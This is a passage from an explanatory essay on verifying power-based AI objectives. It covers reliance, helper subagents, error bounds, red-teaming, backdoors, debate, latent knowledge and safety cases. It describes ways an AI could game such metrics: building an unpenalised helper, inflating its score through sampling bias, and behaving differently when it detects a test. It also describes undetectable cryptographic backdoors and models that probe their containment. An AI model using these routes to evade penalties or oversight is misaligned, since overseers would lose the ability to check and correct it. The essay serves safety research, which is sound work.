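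Users rated the riskier exchanges more favourably than average. This fits the incentive in Oberman's model, though it doesn't show that reliance caused the higher ratings. Ratings were lower than average when users appeared to have acted on distorted judgements or advice, but not when they appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs. The study measures the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether people gradually became less able to manage alone. The ratings still give developers a reason not to treat approval as a sign that people are keeping their power.

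### Power that depends on the system's cooperation

An assistant that maximised human power instead of approval could also make people more reliant on it, because good advice helps them reach their goals. Suppose a driver wants to get to one of eight towns. They find the way 60% of the time alone and 95% of the time with good advice. The table uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2 and no discounting. The last column assumes that hostile advice always sends the driver to the wrong place.

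| Driver | Power with good advice | Power if the advice stops | Power if the adviser turns hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows 20% of the advice | 1.84 bits | 1.53 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Follows 80% of the advice | 2.63 bits | 1.53 bits | −3.12 bits |
| Follows 80%, and can now find the way alone only 20% of the time | 2.36 bits | −1.64 bits | −6.29 bits |

The metric corresponds to the first column of figures, because it calculates what people can do given how the robot will behave. By that standard, even the driver in the last row is better off than the one in the first. Oberman's guarantee is closer to the final column, since it falls as reliance grows, even if the adviser only ever recommends what the person already wanted to do. In that case the disempowerment index would be zero, because the credit for a kind adviser cancels the loss. Detecting this kind of dependence therefore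 requires looking at the guarantee separately.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest two additions to the main objective to hedge against it. One makes the robot assume that it might stop working at any step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that assumed it would never fail would prefer the last row of the table to the first. If it assumed a chance of permanent failure above about one in 3,300 per step, it would prefer the first row, because it would expect the driver to need their own skills one day. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a chance greater than one minus the discount factor, which here is one in 100, so the hedge would easily be strong enough.

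That assumption would discourage useful long projects, because a 1% chance of failure per step roughly halves the time over which the robot effectively plans its own help, from 100 steps to 50. It also wouldn't distinguish the first two rows, because both drivers manage equally well when the advice stops. The robot would still have a reason to make the driver more reliant on it, as long as the driver's skill didn't fade.

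The second hedge, which gave the robot a reason to keep the destroy button in the earlier example, does distinguish between the drivers. If the robot allows for its own possible corruption and adds up the penalties for low power before and after corruption, it prefers the less reliant driver once the chance of corruption exceeds about one in 6,900 per step.

The recipe in the appendix gives a different result if followed literally, because it reverses the sign of the long-term score when a healthy robot looks ahead to a corrupted one. Suppose a person would have 2 bits forever with a healthy robot and 0 bits forever with a corrupted one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty should be 25 in the first case and 100 in the second. But the score is a logarithm, so reversing its sign turns the 100 into 1/100, and the robot would treat its own corruption as an improvement. Adding the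 penalties directly fixes this.

### Helpers that the measure leaves out

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a related gap in attainable-utility penalties. These penalties measure only the agent's own abilities, so an agent could stay weak and build a strong helper, or subagent, to do its main task.

Suppose the penalty covers five auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Building a helper that obeys all its orders would raise each score to 50, for a total penalty of 200. So the agent instead builds a helper that pursues only the main task and refuses every other order. If the helper's work would still make the auxiliary goals easier, the agent can have the helper restrict the agent until each score returns to 10. The penalty is then zero, even though the agent has built a powerful machine to which the penalty does not apply.

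One reply is to add the main task to the goals the penalty covers, because a helper working on that task raises the achievable score even if the agent does nothing more. But ordinary progress raises that score too, so designers would have to separate useful progress from a dangerous gain in ability. Another reply is that the agent would be penalised while building the helper, since the agent could still redirect a half-finished machine. This fails if the agent can build in the restrictions from the start. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability penalty has a similar weakness.

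A third reply is to measure the people around the agent instead of the agent itself. Heitzig and Potham's metric does this. If a helper locks the workshop, the person's power falls just as it would if the robot had locked it, as long as the robot's model includes the helper. This is an advantage over the older penalties.

But the metric then sets no limit on how powerful the machines become. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. People might gain one bit of power while the robot gains twenty, and the score would rise. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people are also gaining power. It matters more if the robot might one day stop cooperating, which their hedges are meant to cover.

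Those hedges apply only to the robot, so the driver could become dependent again if the robot builds a separate machine to give directions. The robot's model assumes that this machine keeps working after the robot fails and stays honest after the robot becomes corrupted. In that model, the driver is safe even with faded skills, so the robot has no reason to preserve them. To prevent this, designers would have to make the robot assume that anything it builds could also fail or turn hostile, possibly at the same moment as the robot.

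## What would have to be shown before the objective could be trusted

Before anyone relies on a power metric, someone has to show that high computed power means high actual power for every plan the robot could find. This is demanding because those plans include ones no human has thought of. A more capable robot can find more such plans, so developers would have to show this again for each stronger system.

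### What a bound on the error would guarantee

Suppose someone shows that the robot's score for every available plan is within e bits of the true value. The plan with the best score then loses at most 2e bits compared with the truly best plan. With S for a plan's score and A for the actual power it gives people, the argument is:

A(chosen plan) ≥ S(chosen plan) − e ≥ S(best plan) − e ≥ A(best plan) − 2e

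The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because the robot picks the plan with the highest score. The worst case can happen. If e is 0.5 bits, a plan worth 4 bits and a plan worth 3 bits may both score 3.5, so the robot may pick the worse one and lose a full bit.

People may care more about not losing what they have than about getting the best plan, and the same bound covers that case. Suppose the robot departs from waiting only when another plan scores more than 2e higher. Errors in the two scores can account for at most 2e of the gap, so that plan can't leave people with less power than waiting would. However, the robot might pass up real gains under this rule, as large as 0.4 bits when e is 0.1 bits.

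All this assumes that the formula would measure power correctly if the model were perfect. If the formula can differ by up to d bits from the power people care about, the possible loss grows to 2(e + d) bits. Engineers can try to estimate e by comparing predictions with events, but nobody knows how to estimate d, because there is no separate measure of the power people care about.

### Good averages and clean tests

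The bound has to hold for every plan, and developers usually measure something weaker. Imagine a million plans, with perfect scores for all but one, which the robot overrates by 10 bits. The average error is 0.00001 bits. If the plans' true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the correlation between scores and true values is about 0.99995. By any ordinary standard this is a superb model. But the best of a million such plans is typically only about 5 bits better than the average plan, so if the overrated plan is an average one, it tops the ranking by about 5 bits and the robot chooses it. (Quantilisation would reduce this risk.)

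Testing runs into the same difficulty. Suppose developers draw 3,000 plans at random, check each one carefully and find no failures. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of plans drawn this way would fail, which still allows for nearly a thousand bad plans in a million. If there is only one, the 3,000 trials have a 99.7% chance of missing it, while a robot that scores all million plans will find it and prefer it.

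A model can also fail systematically when conditions differ from those it was trained on. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs, then fails on unusual backgrounds because it has come to associate foliage with insects. Testing it on more photographs of insects on leaves wouldn't reveal the fault. A human behaviour model that developers fit to ordinary days and check on other ordinary days could have a similar fault, which would first show up when a robot changed people's lives a great deal.

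Capable systems may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress if they do. Tests can miss failures even when models don't behave this way. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it only works if the failures are survivable. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, similarly argues in Asianet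 Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* that "the time for trial and error is over" and that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment.

### Small errors over many steps

A world model predicts one step at a time, so small errors build up over a long plan. Suppose the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the simple bound on the error is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is useless because no probability can be wrong by more than 1. A more careful calculation lowers the bound to 0.63, which is hardly more useful. To be sure of a probability to within 0.01 after 1,000 steps, developers would need a per-step error of about 0.00001.

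Discounting helps, because distant steps count for less, but the sum over goals can undo the benefit. Suppose a person has already attained one goal and can't reach any of the other 999 on the list, so their true power is 0 bits. The model wrongly predicts a 0.001 chance per step of reaching whichever of those goals they pursue. A tester who examined any one of these predictions would probably call the error negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, each unreachable goal gets a capability of about 0.09. At ζ = 2, the 999 false capabilities add about 8.1 to the sum, and the person's computed power rises to 3.2 bits.

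### Five separate obligations

The general claim breaks down into several things that someone would have to show:

- A bound on model error that holds for every plan within the robot's reach, and not just on average.
- A goal set and a human behaviour model that the robot can't influence, whether by choosing the data, by changing people or because developers keep the version with the best score.
- Evidence that increases in the score don't come from narrowing people's options. For each plan, an auditor could list the goals that become harder to reach and ask for a justification.
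- Coverage of everyone the robot affects, including bystanders, and of later periods that discounting makes almost invisible.
- An argument that the definition captures what matters about power. A proof isn't available, because nobody has a formal statement of what people care about to prove it against.

The first of these includes errors in arithmetic. Heitzig and Potham expect large world models to rule out exact calculation, so they plan to estimate capabilities by random sampling. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of reaching each of 1,000 goals, and the robot estimates each chance from 10 simulated attempts. The estimates are right on average, but their squares are too high on average because random variation raises the average of a square. The correct sum of squares is 2.5, or 1.3 bits, while the estimated sum is about 7.25, or 2.9 bits. A robot could therefore raise its score by simulating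 less. Once someone notices this bias, it is easy to remove by multiplying two separate estimates of each chance instead of squaring one.

The first two obligations also conflict. An accurate behaviour model needs recent data, but the robot has already changed the world those data come from. Developers could keep some places free of robots, say 5% of care homes chosen at random, and fit the model to people there. But those residents would go without the robot's help, and their behaviour might be a poor guide to how people act alongside a robot.

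Actual power is at least partly measurable. Researchers could pick people and goals at random, pay each person to attempt the goal, and compare the success rate with the model's prediction. If the model predicts 80%, 1,000 attempts would measure the real rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. This would detect a behaviour model that overestimates everyone's chances, but not if the model badly overrated a single plan that the robot hasn't tried yet. People may also try less hard for a fee than for something they want.

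### Searching for counterexamples

The robot may search out its own errors, so the natural check is to have a red team or a second AI system look for them first. They would search for plans where the computed human power is high but the actual power is low.

The game of Go shows why this is worth doing. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to look for its weaknesses. The adversary beat KataGo more than 97% of the time, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. Millions of ordinary games hadn't revealed the flaw. A follow-up in 2024 tested several defences. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. So a targeted search can find flaws that ordinary use misses, but fixing those flaws doesn't show that none remain.

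OpenAI tests its own containment this way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet, break out of their restrictions or contact agents they should be isolated from. Using the strongest models makes sense, because a search much weaker than the robot's own would prove little.

A breakout is easy to recognise, though, because a message either reached the internet or didn't. A false gain in human power has no such clear sign. To recognise one, the red team needs an account of what people can do that is independent of the robot's model, since an account taken from that model would contain the same errors.

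Designers could estimate how many flaws a red team has missed by using simulated towns, where they know the truth because they built the town. They could plant 50 opportunities for false gains and see how many the team finds. If the team finds 45 of them and 9 flaws that nobody planted, a rough estimate is that there were 10 unplanted flaws and one remains. That estimate assumes the unplanted flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, which is doubtful because the flaws that survive several rounds of searching are probably the well-hidden ones.

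### Backdoors that no test can detect

A longer search wouldn't find some flaws. In 2022, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how a dishonest contractor could train a model that behaves normally except on inputs containing a particular digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. On standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who tests the model for as long as time allows will never find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. A contractor who supplied a model of human power could use this method to add 10 bits to the score of any plan that contained the right code.

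They also proved a stronger result for one training method. With that method, even an auditor who can see the training data and every number inside the model can't distinguish the tampered version from an untampered one. The contractor follows the training procedure exactly and interferes only with the random numbers it uses.

These results defeat the hope that enough questioning could certify any model whatever its origin, but they have limits:

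- Someone has to plant the backdoor. Ordinary modelling errors don't have cryptography to hide behind.
- A robot without the key is in the same position as the auditor, so its search won't come across the trigger either. The danger comes from whoever holds the key, which could include a robot that trained the model itself.
- The stronger result covers simple networks with one hidden layer, and an auditor who supplied the random numbers would block that attack.
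- Removing a backdoor may not require detecting it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that for some simple kinds of function, a user can recover the right answer by questioning the model at randomly shifted points and combining the replies.

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues brought the idea closer to current systems by building cryptographic triggers into transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The evidence for a power metric therefore has to cover who trained the model, on what data and with what checks, as well as how the finished model answers questions.

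### Checking with independent models

Another approach is to score each plan with several models and keep only the lowest score. If each of five models overrates one in 1,000 plans of a certain kind, and their errors are independent, all five overrate the same plan only once in 10¹⁵ plans. A search through a million plans would almost never find a plan that all five overrate.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If only one error in 100 comes from something that all five models share, such as the same training data, they all make the same error on about one plan in 100,000. A search through a million plans would then include about ten such plans.

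Systems built separately can still make the same errors. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people tend to find the same cases hard. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that using groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, since all the models in a group sometimes made similar errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of questions, when two language models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

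For human power, all the models would lack data on goals that people have never pursued. Designers could vary the assumptions that fill this gap, so that one model treats a routine as a habit and another as a choice. Taking the lowest score would then keep the robot from being rewarded for power that may not exist. It would also make the robot undervalue anything new, since the models' scores differ most for unfamiliar plans.

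### Debate and arguments that people can check

A plan for a city may be too complicated for any person to assess. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed addressing this problem with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who has won. The judge only has to follow one line of the argument. If one system claims that no plan in a set has a false score, its opponent names a plan that does. The first system has to say which part of the objection is wrong, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check, such as whether a certain resident knew that a door was open. Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of questions than by checking a single system's evidence.

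Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main objection in 2020. A dishonest debater can make a 1,000-step argument in which one step is false but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is wrong, but a judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding the error. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which one system breaks the argument into steps and the other gives each step a probability. They proved that the honest debater can win without much more computing power than the dishonest one, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A claim about power over 1,000 steps could easily fail that condition, as the false figure of 3.2 bits did.

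Experiments give debate moderate support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But the debaters could back up their claims with quotations that the judges knew were real, and a debate about what someone would do if they wanted something else has no text to quote.

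Prover–verifier schemes train a system to write arguments that a weaker one can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used school mathematics problems to train a small model to judge solutions and a larger one to write them. The larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small model accepted when in an honest role, and wrong solutions that would fool the small model when in a deceptive one. People with little time then found the honest solutions easier to check. But the training relied on problems with known answers, and trainers have few known answers to questions about human power.

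In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched how debate could support a full argument for the safety of an AI system that does research. One of the argument's four main claims is that the setting can tolerate some errors. A developer could make that claim more easily about a research assistant whose results other people check than about a robot that can permanently take away people's options.

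### Finding out what the model already represents

The robot's model may contain the truth even when the score doesn't reflect it. Suppose the robot plays a message saying that a door is unlocked, but nobody is in the room to hear it. The model may represent the room as empty, while the part that computes the score treats the resident as informed. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. They wanted to train a reporter that reads the model's internal state and answers questions truthfully.

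Training may fail to distinguish a reporter that gives the answer the model's internal state supports from one that predicts what a human with the same evidence would believe and gives that answer instead. The two reporters agree on every question the trainers can check and differ only where the human would be fooled.

Measurement-tampering detection is a narrower version of the task. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four test sets in which several measurements indicate that something happened, and the detector has to determine whether it did or whether the measurements were tampered with. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but were well short of perfect. In the same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt, then looked for the right answers inside the models.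 Their best method closed 89% of the gap between wrong and right contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. So the information is often present inside the model, and fairly simple methods can extract it.

Those tools work on models that nobody had trained to evade them. If developers use a tool's readings to decide which robots to keep, they begin to select for robots that the tool misreads, which is an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's guidelines include a rule to prevent the same mistake with written reasoning. The Indian Express reports that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could teach the model to leave its real reasons out. Even a perfect reporter would repeat the model's mistakes, as an honest predictor would.

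### Formal guarantees

Only a proof could cover every plan without examining each one. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For human power, the specification might be that every resident can leave the building within five minutes with a probability of at least 99%.

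Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism in the same year. He argued that a proof applies to a model, and that nobody has a model of people, bodies and cities accurate enough for a proof about it to carry over to the real world. Even the best-known successes, which are much smaller in scale, depend on assumptions about the real world. In 2009, developers proved that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires, but the proof assumed that the computer's hardware works correctly. The developers also had a specification to check the code against, and nobody has a comparable one for a person.

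The model doesn't have to be exact. It can describe a range of possible worlds, and the verifier can prove that the plan is acceptable in all of them. The proof holds as long as the real world is in that range. But the wider the range, the less the verifier can prove. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a range allowing an error of 0.001 per step may permit almost anything after 1,000 steps. The most developed guarantee from 2026, Bengio and colleagues' theorem about their predictor, also depends on quantities that nobody has yet shown to be small.

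Proofs look more promising for the parts of a system that engineers design. They could prove that a lock always opens from the inside, or that the robot's software can't write to the file containing the goal set. The second proof would meet part of one obligation, but it wouldn't stop the robot from changing what people want.

### Safety cases for training

A developer would eventually have to combine all this evidence into one argument that other people can challenge. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend borrowing the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls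 would prevent one, the system wouldn't cause one even though it could, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. A developer who relies on a power objective is making the third kind of argument, which is a claim about what the objective leads the robot to do.

OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

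*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers, who include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new finding might undermine the case, the company pauses every run that depends on it.

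A power objective would suit this procedure in one respect, because the person writing the dissent would have an exact claim to refute. A single plan with high computed power and low actual power would refute it. Developers of ordinary assistants have no such formula to test. But the guidelines are mostly about catching misbehaviour during training, and a robot that perfectly satisfied a flawed formula wouldn't be misbehaving by that standard. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, where most of the people who might lose power are.

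Outside reactions have been mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that doing everything on the list would put developers far ahead of where they are now, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced intelligence. One of his worries is the habit of listing risks, since an argument that deals with each listed risk doesn't address the others. The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that have come out of alignment research and call for a rethink of their foundations.

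By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a working process. It said it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and depends heavily on containment and monitoring. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is an argument from outside controls. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the following month OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They want the test at the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. Outsiders can't yet verify the capability figures that OpenAI published to support the proposal.

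Containing a robot is an awkward substitute for being able to trust its power objective, because a robot that can't affect people's lives can't empower them either. Developers could instead begin with jobs that have few enough possible plans to check them all. A robot that sets 12 doors once a day, each open or locked, has 4,096 possible plans. Engineers could examine every one and ask the residents which rooms they need to reach. If the robot may reset the doors every hour, it has about 5 × 10⁸⁶ possible plans a day, which is too many to inspect.
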